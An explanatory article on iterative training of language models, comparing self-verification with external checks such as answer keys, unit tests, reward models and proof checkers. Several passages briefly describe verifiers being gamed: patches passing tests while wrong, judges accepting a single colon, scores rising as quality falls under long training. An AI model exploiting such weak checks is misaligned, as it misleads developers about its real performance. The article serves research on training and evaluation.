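# Can external verification raise the limit that self-verification sets on iterative training?

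## What does iterative training mean, and who can check the outputs?

Iterative training improves a language model using text the model has written. The model attempts a set of problems many times, a check separates the better attempts from the worse ones, and training makes the better ones more likely. The cycle then repeats with the improved model. Developers use the method most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check whether an answer is right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that training against such automatic checks now underpins most open reasoning models.

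The generator is the model that writes the outputs and is being trained. The verifier judges those outputs, and can be a program, a person, a second model, or the generator itself with a different prompt. In self-verification, the generator judges its own outputs without outside information, so it needs no answer key or human marker. However, performance usually stops improving after a few rounds, at a level called the self-verification bound. External verification uses information that the generator does not supply. Whether it raises this bound, and by how much, is an open question.

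### One round of training

Most schemes of this kind share three steps, which *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls generation, verification and update. A school competition problem can illustrate them. If a, b and c are whole numbers from 1 to 5, for how many of the 125 possible choices is (a + b)(a + c)(b + c) not a multiple of 4? The answer is 48.

In the first step, the generator writes several solutions. Suppose it writes eight, of which three end in 48 and five in some other number. The solutions need to vary, because eight identical ones would leave nothing to choose between. In the second step, the verifier gives each solution a score, often just 1 or 0. The third step changes the generator to make high-scoring solutions more likely, which is commonly done in one of two ways.

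Rejection sampling, the simpler method, discards the solutions that the verifier rejects and trains the generator to imitate the rest, as if a person had written them. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used version for language models, each solution gets a weight equal to its reward minus the average reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. With three right out of eight, the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each correct solution gets a weight of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. The update makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the generator learns nothing from that problem.

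Song and colleagues describe both updates as multiplying the old generator's probability for each output by a weight w that depends on the verifier's score s. The new generator approximates the result. Rejection sampling sets w = 1 above a threshold score and w = 0 below it. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting away from the old model amounts to w = exp(s/β), where a smaller β means a weaker penalty and a stronger preference for high scores. Because a probability of zero stays zero when multiplied, the verifier in this description can only select among outputs the generator already produces.

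Fresh samples seem to matter more than the choice between the two updates. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with each update, using the same kind of answer check. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 23.6% to 52.3% with plain rejection sampling and to 56.3% with GRPO. A small correction for out-of-date samples brought rejection sampling to 56.1%. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared the two on a synthetic counting task where the model started at 67.3%. Rejection sampling on a single batch of solutions from the untrained model left accuracy at 66.9%, while GRPO raised it to 77.8%. When rejection sampling drew new solutions from the current model in each of three rounds, it reached 70.1%. This closed only part of the gap with GRPO, though GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times.

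### Verifier errors, pass@k and the two kinds of reward

A verifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. The counting problem above is based on a real example from *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), in which the model Qwen3-8B checked its own solution and accepted its wrong answer of 14. A false negative is a correct answer that the verifier rejects, as when a program that compares text rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2".

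The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts. If the verifier accepts two of the three solutions that end in 48 and one of the five that do not, its TPR is 67% and its FPR is 20%. The check raises the share of correct solutions from three in eight to two in three. How much it helps depends on the difficulty of the problem. If p is the share of the generator's outputs that are correct, the share of accepted outputs that are correct is p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR). On a problem that the generator gets right once in a hundred tries, only about 3% of the solutions the same verifier accepts are correct, up from 1% before the check.

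The rates also depend on the generator, because a better generator makes more plausible mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of a weak generator's wrong outputs but only 17% of a stronger one's.

Generators are usually measured by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The counting problem counts as solved under pass@8 because at least one of its eight solutions ends in 48. Under pass@1, the ordinary single-attempt accuracy, it scores 3/8. Training can raise pass@1 without raising pass@k for larger k. In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%, depending on the training problems. But given 64 attempts, the untrained model already solved 98% of a sample of 100 problems, and the trained models solved about 96%. Training had made the model more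 reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Coverage refers to whether the generator finds correct answers often enough for a verifier to pick any out.

The two main kinds of reinforcement learning differ in where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the generator trains to score well with that model. For the counting problem, teachers might read pairs of solutions and mark the clearer explanation. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a version that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with an automatic check. For the same problem, a program finds the final number in the solution and gives a reward only if it is 48. Developers then don't need to collect preferences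 or train a reward model, as *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) points out. They often combine the two methods. Training for DeepSeek-R1, the model that made RLVR popular, started with verifiable rewards and used imitation and preference training in the final stages to improve the model's language, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026).

### Where the verdict can come from

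Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, rank sources of verification from formal proof checkers down to a model's assessment of itself. Sources lower in the ranking are less reliable but cover a wider range of tasks. Self-improvement also weakens down the ranking, which they call a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), another survey, describes the drop in reliability as a cliff at the point where results can no longer be checked mechanically. The table follows roughly the same order, with more rows.

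| Source of verification | Outside information | Cost | Tasks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checkers and exact interpreters | The rules of logic or of a programming language | Little per check, but stating a problem formally takes skill | Formal mathematics; what a given program does |
| Known answers | A correct final answer | Almost nothing per check, but someone must first have solved the problem | Problems with a short, definite answer |
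| Unit tests | Inputs paired with the outputs a correct program must give | A program run per check, plus the writing of the tests | Programming |
| Trained reward models | Human preferences or correctness labels, in compressed form | Labels, a training run, then a model call per output | Almost anything, including open-ended writing |
| Other language models | Whatever the second model knows and the generator does not | One or more model calls per output | Almost anything a prompt or marking scheme can describe |
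| Human raters | Human knowledge and preference at first hand | The most money and time per output | Anything a person can follow |
| The model itself | None | Extra calls to the generator | Anything the generator can attempt |

Even the checks in the top row are imperfect. Lean, the most widely used proof checker in this field, can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched five collections of Lean problems and their variants and found 4,833 suspected defects, 398 of them with a machine-checked demonstration that the statement was unprovable or empty. The checker can also have bugs. A July release by Lean (2026) fixed a flaw in the kernel, the trusted core of the system, that allowed a malicious program to get a false theorem accepted.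 Still, people can find these faults and fix them once, which isn't true of the faults in the lower rows.

Answer keys tend to reject correct answers, whereas unit tests tend to accept wrong ones. In one measurement that Gupta and Joshi collect, a rule-based answer checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems. On general science questions, where a right answer can take many forms, such checkers accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers. Unit tests miss mistakes because they try only some of the possible inputs. In 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, a persistent attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Both kinds of program give results immediately and at almost no cost, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes, so developers prefer tasks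 that these programs can check.

Reward models and the verifiers below them can check more kinds of output, but their errors are less predictable. Gupta and Joshi cite a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500, and judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon. They also cite a reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, so the kind of verifier does not determine whether it will tend to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. A marking scheme can make a judge's task more definite. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the judge decides whether the response meets each criterion in a weighted list, and the reward is the sum of the weighted verdicts. Long training against any type of learned scorer can also raise the score while true quality falls.

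Human raters are the hardest to place in the table. Their preference is the standard on matters of taste, and a reward model is a copy of it. But they make mistakes on long derivations. Gupta and Joshi estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a large set of step-by-step marks on mathematical solutions. Human raters are near the bottom of the table because they are inconsistent in this way, though that is arguably too low for open-ended work.

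In the last row, a generator can judge its own answers directly or take a majority vote among them. One study in the same survey found the majority answer wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems and on 73% of those from AIME 2024, a harder competition. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) finds that self-verification yields better training data when the same model checks consistency, facts and correctness in sequence than when it is simply asked for a verdict.

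Whether verification is external depends on where its information comes from, so using an outside tool is not enough to make it external. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, show this with a small model that they had trained to misread "at most n" as "fewer than n". The model wrote its own tasks and programs to compute the answers, and a Python interpreter ran the programs. The interpreter made no errors, but on all 431 tasks of this type that the experimenters could check in the first round of one run, the answer key contained the misreading because the programs did. After three rounds of training on such keys, the model read the phrase correctly in at most 3% of its answers to test questions. When a copy of the model without the misreading wrote the programs instead, the figure rose to between 23% and 58%. The interpreter was the same in both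 cases, so the difference came from which model wrote the programs.

### What counts as raising the bound

An external verifier raises the limit if, once more rounds of training no longer help, the generator solves a larger share of new problems than it would have under self-verification. Suppose a self-verified run levels off at 60% after ten rounds. An external verifier that gets the same model to 60% in three rounds, but no further, saves computing time without raising the limit. With another verifier, the model might trail the self-verified run for the first ten rounds but level off at 75%, which would raise the limit by 15 points.

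How fast a model improves is a poor guide to the level it finally reaches. In the experiments of Xiong and colleagues, rejection sampling improved faster than GRPO over the first 100 to 200 iterations and then fell behind. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes mathematically whether a verifier's errors merely slow learning or change where it ends. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), systematic errors planted in a verifier produced all three of the outcomes in the title. Training runs stop when the budget runs out, and at that point a run that is only slow looks just like one that has hit a lower ceiling, so a convincing comparison needs runs that continue until their curves flatten.

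Choosing among answers at test time differs from iterative training because it leaves the generator unchanged. A verifier that picks the best of 64 solutions to the counting problem may well give the user 48 every time, but without the verifier, the generator's accuracy drops back to where it was. A test of the bound therefore scores the generator's single, unaided attempts at new problems. It scores them against the correct answers, because a generator can learn to produce wrong answers that the verifier used in training accepts.

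## Why does training on self-checked outputs stop improving?

A model can learn from its own judgments only while they separate its better outputs from its worse ones. These judgments become less useful with each round of training, because the model produces fewer outputs that it recognizes as wrong, and most of the remaining errors are ones it accepts. Song and colleagues measure how useful the judgments still are by the generation-verification gap, which is the rise in average quality when the verifier's scores are used to reweight the generator's outputs, before any training.

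### Measuring what a verifier can add

Let J(f) stand for the average quality of the outputs of a generator f. For problems with one right answer, J(f) is just single-attempt accuracy. Let f[w] be the same generator after a verifier g's scores have reweighted its outputs. The gap is the difference in quality between the two:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w]) − J(f)

In self-verification, f and g are the same model. In the counting problem, three of the eight solutions were correct, and the verifier accepted two of the correct solutions and one of the five incorrect ones. J(f) is therefore 37.5%, J(f[w]) is 66.7%, and the gap is 29 percentage points. A verifier that accepted correct and incorrect solutions at the same rate would have a gap of zero, however strict it was.

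The gain from one round of training follows almost immediately. Training aims the new generator, f′, at the reweighted one but copies it imperfectly. If the copying error costs at most ε in average quality, then J(f′) ≥ J(f[w]) − ε. Subtracting J(f) from both sides gives:

J(f′) − J(f) ≥ gap(f, g) − ε

With a gap of 4 points and a copying error of 1 point, a round of training is guaranteed to gain at least 3 points. Once the gap shrinks to the size of the copying error, the guaranteed gain is zero. A model could in principle gain more than this minimum, for instance if practice on easy problems helped with harder ones. Song and colleagues allow for this but did not see it in their experiments.

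### A worked example

Suppose that, for every problem in a set, 50% of a generator's answers are correct, 35% are wrong and fail its own check, and 15% are wrong but pass it. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the check accepts every correct answer and that training copies the accepted answers perfectly.

| Answers | Before training | One round of self-checking | Two rounds of self-checking | One round with a stricter verifier |
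|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 77% | 77% | 91% |
| Wrong, and the self-check rejects them | 35% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong, but the self-check accepts them | 15% | 23% | 23% | 9% |

The first round discards 35 of every 100 answers. Of the 65 that remain, 50 are correct, or 77%. In the second round, the check accepts every output, so all outputs get the same weight and the gap is zero. More rounds would leave accuracy at 77%. The verifier in the last column also rejects two thirds of the 15 errors that the self-check accepts. This leaves 5 errors and raises accuracy to 50/55, or 91%.

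An outside verifier can raise the limit in this example only if it rejects errors that the model's own check accepts. A verifier that caught only the 35 wrong answers the model's check already catches would leave the limit at 77%, even if it were a far larger model.

The example assumes that the check gives the same verdict on an answer each time, which seems roughly true of large models. When Song and colleagues sampled 64 verdicts on each of a set of answers, the larger models' verdicts hardly varied on most answers. But asking a different question can change the verdict. Song and colleagues also compared three self-checks for Qwen-2 72B: a one-word verdict, a short justification followed by a verdict, and a score out of ten. On school arithmetic problems, the gaps were 2.4, 2.5 and 2.1 points when each check was used alone, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three. Combining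 the checks caught more of the model's errors without any outside information, so the limit may differ from one self-check to another.

### What happens over repeated rounds

Song and colleagues ran the full loop on four Qwen-1.5 models, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, using school word problems from GSM8K. Each model solved the problems, wrote a brief justification and a verdict for each solution, and then trained using those verdicts, by rejection sampling or a form of reinforcement learning. Before training, the 7B model was right 53% of the time and had a gap of 4.1 points, while the 72B model was right 75% of the time and had a gap of 3.6 points.

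The gap fell at a similar rate in models of every size and was almost zero within two or three rounds. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, this took four rounds. When the 7B model checked answers with a one-word verdict instead of a justification, its gap closed in a single round, because that check immediately pushed accuracy on each problem toward 0% or 100%.

A model's size did affect how much it could gain. A model that is already right 99% of the time can improve by only one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also calculate a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each problem by the room left for improvement. When Qwen-1.5 models scored their own GSM8K answers out of ten, the relative gap was 3% for the 1.8B model and 15% for the 72B model. The 0.5B model solved 11% of the problems but had a gap of about zero under the same check, so it had nothing to learn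 from its own scores.

In the first round, the 7B and 14B models improved by more than their gap because they also learned to format their answers as the marking program required. When a study reports only accuracy before and after self-training, readers can easily mistake this effect for better reasoning.

Pass@k rose over the rounds for small k and fell for large k. Song and colleagues suggest that the model fails to recognize correct answers that it rarely produces, and so converges on a wrong one. If the generator gets a problem right in 5% of attempts, it has a 96% chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts. If self-verified training cuts the 5% to 0.1%, that chance drops to 6%. Single-attempt accuracy on the problem drops by less than five points, which gains on other problems can easily hide. When Song and colleagues used the correct answers as the verifier instead, pass@k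 did not fall.

This loss of variety limits how much an outside verifier can help later. The gap is zero if the verifier cannot tell the remaining outputs apart, and a better verifier can help with that. But the gap is also zero if the outputs are all the same, however good the verifier is. In the worked example, training with the stricter verifier would reach 91% whether it was introduced in the first round or the hundredth, because the example keeps some correct answers to every problem. In real training, the correct answers to some problems may have nearly disappeared by the time an outside verifier is introduced.

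### Why the end point depends on what the model already believes

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) describes self-training as sharpening, in which the model shifts probability toward the responses it already rates most highly. The gains come from what the paper calls hidden knowledge: a model can often recognize good responses that it seldom produces. Sharpening makes these responses more common, but it does the same for wrong responses that the model rates highly.

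Majority voting is a simple case, in which every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is right. If learning on one problem had no effect on the others, final accuracy would equal the share of problems whose most likely answer was right at the start. For the model in Gupta and Joshi's survey whose majority answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems, the limit would be 74%.

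In practice, training on one problem affects the model's answers to others. The usual version of the method takes a new vote at every training step, so the majority can switch from a wrong answer to the right one, or the reverse. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the reward is reliable only while the correct answer has the majority.

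Self-verified training can also peak and then decline. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) compares majority-vote training with training on known answers, using competition problems that the models had not trained on. The two methods brought similar improvements early in training, and at its best the majority-vote method roughly doubled the original model's score. Longer training could make performance collapse. The paper's remedy is to stop early. A small set of problems with known answers can show when to stop, which is a modest use of outside information. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) still describes it as unsettled when training without labels works.

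### Tasks where self-checking adds little

Self-verification depends on checking being easier than answering, and for some tasks it is no easier. The table gives the accuracy of three Qwen-2 models in Song and colleagues' experiments, with the gap in points in brackets. The trivia figures come from one-word verdicts, and the others from verdicts given after brief reasoning.

| Task | 0.5B | 7B | 72B |
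|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 26.2% (+0.2) | 76.4% (+2.4) | 81.7% (+2.5) |
| Trivia (Natural Questions) | 6.5% (−0.1) | 29.1% (+0.8) | 41.5% (+0.3) |
| Sudoku on a 4 × 4 grid | 0.7% (−0.1) | 2.1% (−0.1) | 8.8% (+17.0) |

On trivia, the gap was below one point at every model size, which Song and colleagues attribute to a model needing the same fact to check an answer as to give it. Checking a completed Sudoku grid only requires looking for repeated numbers, yet only the largest models in some families could use their own checks. For Qwen-2 72B, those checks nearly tripled accuracy. The smaller models apparently lacked the reasoning to apply the rules reliably. A short program could check every grid without error and with almost no compute, so for small models an outside check is far stronger than a self-check on this task.

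In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) reach a different conclusion about factual questions. They trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, using ten differently worded sentences for each fact. After each pass through the sentences, they tested whether a model could state a fact and whether it could judge a proposed answer. In every model family, models learned to judge answers before they learned to state the facts, but this gap usually closed with more training. Later training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the models forgot how to state the facts faster than how to recognize them.

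Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial models. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap because the models in that study had seen the trivia often enough to answer questions as well as they could check answers.

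That explanation doesn't fit the accuracy figures well. Qwen-2 72B got most of the trivia questions wrong, so its ability to answer had hardly converged at a high level. A mixture of facts it had learned well and facts it had not learned at all would fit them better. The two studies also differed in what the models checked. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, whereas Song and colleagues had each model judge its own mistakes, which are the wrong answers it is most likely to accept as correct.

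A model that has just learned to recognize a fact may almost never state it, which leaves a filter few correct answers to keep for training. Davidson and colleagues did not test self-improvement methods, and a gap like the one they found between recognizing and stating facts might be more useful for choosing among answers from another source. They also observed that after training replaced one answer with another, models stated the new answer but accepted both, so a self-check might let outdated answers through.

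### Predicting the level at which progress stops

The gap shows when self-verified training is close to its limit, but not what the model's final level will be. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tries to calculate that level from a few measured quantities. The uncertainty of the generator, which the paper calls the solver, is U_s. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to its own answers, so a lower value means a more confident model. U_v is the same measure for answers that the model has selected. To select an answer, the model scores 16 answers to a problem, discards those with poor scores, and keeps the most probable of the rest, after adjusting for length.

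Sun and colleagues assume that a single force, E, drives both quantities down, and that E depends on the difference between them, G = U_s − U_v:

dU_s/dt = −αE

dU_v/dt = −βE

E = kG − b

Here t is training time, and α, β, k and b are constants that the researchers estimate from the training run. The solver improves faster than the verifier, so α is larger than β. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b). The difference G therefore shrinks exponentially toward b/k, where the force is zero.

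If U_s,0 and U_v,0 are the starting values, G shrinks by U_s,0 − U_v,0 − b/k in total. For every α − β that G loses, the solver's uncertainty falls by α. Its final value is therefore:

U_s,∞ = (αU_v,0 − βU_s,0 + αb/k) / (α − β)

Suppose U_s starts at 100 and U_v at 80, with α = 3, β = 1 and b/k = 4. G shrinks by 16, from 20 to 4. The solver's uncertainty falls by 3/2 of that, from 100 to 76, and the verifier's falls by 1/2 of it, from 80 to 72. The formula also gives (240 − 100 + 12)/2 = 76 for the solver.

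Starting with a better verifier lowers the solver's final value. If U_v started at 70 instead of 80, the solver would end at 61, so a 10-point advantage in verification becomes a 15-point advantage in the result. In this example, how much the verifier improves during training has a larger effect. The solver would stop at 84 if the verifier did not improve at all (β = 0), and at 52 if the verifier improved two thirds as fast as the solver (β = 2).

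Sun and colleagues fitted these curves to ten passes of self-training and accounted for more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. This is weaker support than it sounds, because an exponential curve with adjustable constants fits most quantities that change quickly and then level off. Sun and colleagues call the model phenomenological, meaning that it describes the shape of the curves without deriving them from how neural networks learn. The model also oddly implies that, with the other numbers in the example unchanged, a worse solver that started at 110 would end at 71, ahead of the one that started at 100. Real models would presumably differ in their constants too, but the formula gives no way to know these before a run begins.

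A more serious problem is that uncertainty measures a model's confidence, not whether its answers are correct. Training directly lowers the uncertainty of the selected answers, so uncertainty will almost certainly fall even if those answers are wrong. In most of the experiments, accuracy did rise as uncertainty fell. For Phi-4-mini, accuracy on the MATH training problems rose from 30% to 45%. But for Phi-3.5-mini on the same problems, the correlation between uncertainty and accuracy was slightly positive, at about 0.17, while the theory depends on a strong negative correlation. In one version of that experiment, uncertainty and accuracy both fell after several passes, which would count as progress toward the limit under the formula. The formula can estimate where a model's confidence will settle, but predicting accuracy requires known answers to check that accuracy still rises with confidence.

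### How fixed is the bound?

A model that has stopped improving under one training procedure may still improve under another. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* first trained Qwen3-8B against known answers until it stopped improving, at 23.7% on a set of hard mathematics problems. It then had the model criticize and revise its solutions during training, and rewarded it when the final version was correct. The model's accuracy on first attempts, before any criticism or revision, rose to 29.8%. When a separately trained verifier wrote the criticism, it rose to 31.2%, so most of the improvement came from changing the procedure rather than from the better verifier. Known answers supplied the reward throughout, so this was not pure self-verification, but a plateau observed with any single method may likewise not be the model's limit.

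The bound could also move if the verifier improved along with the generator, as it does with a larger β in Sun and colleagues' equations. There is little evidence that verifiers improve this way without outside labels. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports that a model became a better judge as its answers improved, but the experiment lasted only three rounds. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), accuracy at judging reasoning steps rose, fell and then rose again.

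*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) tested two kinds of self-judgment on general instructions, and both did worse in the third round. One Llama-3 model that acted as its own judge went from winning about 22% of comparisons against a reference model to winning below 20%. The paper suggests that reusing the same prompts in every round may have contributed, in which case the setup caused part of the drop.

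Learning to solve problems better does not reliably make a model better at judging solutions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems and measured how their accuracy at judging another model's solutions changed. The smallest model's accuracy stayed near 46%, the middle model's fell from 60% to 55%, and the largest model's rose from 64% to 69%.

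Chen and colleagues also trained the same models only to judge their own solutions, with no reward for solving problems. The models' accuracy as judges rose to between 62% and 70%, and they became about as good at solving problems as the models trained to solve them. The smallest averaged 21.7% across six benchmarks, against 20.2% for the same model trained to solve problems, and the largest averaged 38.4%, against 38.9%. Learning to judge solutions can evidently improve a model's answers too. However, the judges' training labels came from an answer key. The models later checked their work without help, but they had learned to do so from outside information, so their gains count as evidence for external verification.

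## Does checking against known correct answers raise the bound?

Checking against known answers usually raises the level at which a model stops improving with training, because an answer key rejects wrong answers that the model would accept when checking itself. How much it helps depends on how well the model already checks its own work. The most direct evidence comes from Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), who trained the same models on the same logic puzzles using either an answer key or the model's own checks (*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*).

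### The puzzles and the two verifiers

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, everyone is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The solver must work out who is which. Suppose Anna says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". If Anna were a knave, her statement would be false and Ben would be a knight. But then Ben's statement would be true and Anna would be a knight, which is a contradiction. So Anna is a knight, and since her statement is true, Ben is a knave. Each extra person doubles the number of possible answers, from 4 with two people to 256 with eight.

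In the self-verified training, the model received puzzles without solutions and produced every solution and verdict itself. Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. In the basic version, which used a 60% threshold, Qi and colleagues labelled a solution correct if at least 10 of the 16 verdicts approved it and wrong if at most 6 did. They discarded the rest.

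They then paired solutions labelled correct with solutions labelled wrong, and trained the model by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which minimizes this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β[r(preferred) − r(rejected)])

Here r(y) is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for solution y to the old model's. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference between the two solutions' r values. Before training, both r values are zero, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred solution gains probability relative to the rejected one.

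In the comparison runs, a program labelled the solutions by matching them against the known answers. Qi and colleagues call this oracle supervision. The rest of the procedure was the same. Most training used puzzles with two or three people, and the tests used puzzles with two to eight.

### Results for the 4B model

The table gives Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on single attempts at new puzzles. In the curriculum runs, the second round of training used puzzles with four or five people.

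| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| One self-verified round | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Two self-verified rounds | 74.2% | 46.9% | 20.3% | 43.3% |
| Three self-verified rounds | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| Self-verified curriculum, two rounds | 76.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| One round with known answers | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
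| One self-verified round, then one with known answers | 82.4% | 58.6% | 30.2% | 53.2% |
| Curriculum with known answers, two rounds | 84.2% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |

Self-verified training gained 9.7 points in the first round, 2.6 in the second and 0.8 in the third. One round with known answers did better than all three. The fairest comparison is between the two curriculum runs, which had the same number of rounds and the same puzzles. The model trained with known answers scored 53.3%, 8.5 points higher than the 44.8% from self-verification. Its lead over the first self-verified result is larger, at 12.6 points, but that difference is between two rounds of training and one.

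The difference between the two limits may be larger than 8.5 points. Self-verified training had almost stopped helping, but the second round with known answers still added 6.7 points, and Qi and colleagues did not run a third. The table also uses the best result from four voting thresholds at each self-verified stage. With the other three thresholds, the model scored between 40.4% and 42.6% after the third round.

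The verifier used in the last round largely determined the final level. When Qi and colleagues ran the curriculum with self-verification first and known answers second, the model reached 53.3%, the same as with known answers in both rounds. In the reverse order, it reached at most 48.0%. Known answers could still help late in training because the model still produced many correct solutions that a better verifier could select. After three self-verified rounds, it solved 79% of the puzzles when given 32 attempts, about the same as before training, but only 44% of its single attempts were right.

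Using known answers instead of self-verification in the second round raised accuracy on puzzles of every size, by 8 points on the smallest, 12 on the middle group and 10 on the largest. On puzzles with six to eight people, accuracy rose from 20% to 30%, although the model had trained only on puzzles with two or three.

### Models that check their own work well

Qi and colleagues also tried a more elaborate form of self-verification, in which the model criticized and revised its own solution up to four times. Whenever the model judged an earlier version wrong and a later one correct, the two became a training pair. The next table compares the better of the two self-verified methods with one round that used known answers.

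| Model | Before training | Best self-verified result | Known answers | Share of the known-answer gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 30.6% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 87% |

For the 12B model, self-verification with revision worked almost as well as checking against the answer key. The 0.8-point difference is within measurement error, and on the largest puzzles the self-verified model scored slightly higher (27.5% against 27.0%). If a model can find and fix most of its own mistakes, an answer key helps it less.

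However, this does not show that the two methods have the same limit. The program with the answer key labelled only first drafts, while the self-verified model also benefited from revision, so the methods differed in more than the verifier. Qi and colleagues also gave the 12B model only one round with known answers, and a second round added almost 7 points for the 4B model.

Model size matters less than the quality of self-verification. Qwen2.5-7B is larger than Gemma 3 4B but gained only 2 points from self-verification. On a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions, the untrained Gemma 3 4B accepted 52% of the correct ones and 42% of the incorrect ones. The 1B model accepted 32% and 30%, so its verdicts were close to guesses. When the 4B model revised 100 solutions once each, it corrected 27 but made 12 correct ones wrong. The 1B model made about as many solutions wrong as it corrected.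 It gained less than 5 points even when its solutions were checked against known answers, probably because it seldom produced a correct one to learn from.

Self-verified training also made the 4B model a better verifier, without outside labels. After one round, it accepted 62% of the correct solutions and only 18% of the incorrect ones, though the sample is small. Even so, accuracy had nearly stopped improving two rounds later.

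Self-verification helped less on ordinary reasoning problems. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on 20,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, a collection that includes proofs and open-ended science questions. Accuracy rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500 and from 84.5% to 87.4% on word problems with tables, but slipped from 89.2% to 89.0% on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-7B gained 2.5 points on MATH-500 and lost half a point on Knights and Knaves puzzles. Doubling the data to 40,000 examples slightly lowered Gemma's scores on the table problems and Knights and Knaves. Because many of the questions have no answer that a program can check, Qi and colleagues could not compare self-verification with checking against known answers. We therefore can't tell from these small gains how much an outside check would add.

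### Where the curves part in longer runs

Qi and colleagues trained for a few rounds on fixed batches of solutions. Other researchers have run reinforcement learning for hundreds of steps, with fresh solutions at each step. They compared rewards based on known answers with internal rewards, which come from the model's own outputs. The most common internal reward is majority voting. Another, self-certainty, rewards the model for confident predictions.

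Majority voting can keep pace with known answers early on, partly because both give the same reward whenever the majority answer is right. Wrong majority answers do limited damage because each training step combines hundreds of problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* finds that the errors on different problems push the model in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out. In one batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

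In the same experiment, the two methods had begun to differ after 20 steps. Single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by similar amounts, 23.7 points with majority voting and 26.2 with known answers. But the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 attempts had risen from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority voting, compared with 84.5% with known answers. This second accuracy is a rough guide to the highest accuracy a model can reach by training with majority voting. By this measure, the limit was already about 7 points higher with known answers than with majority voting.

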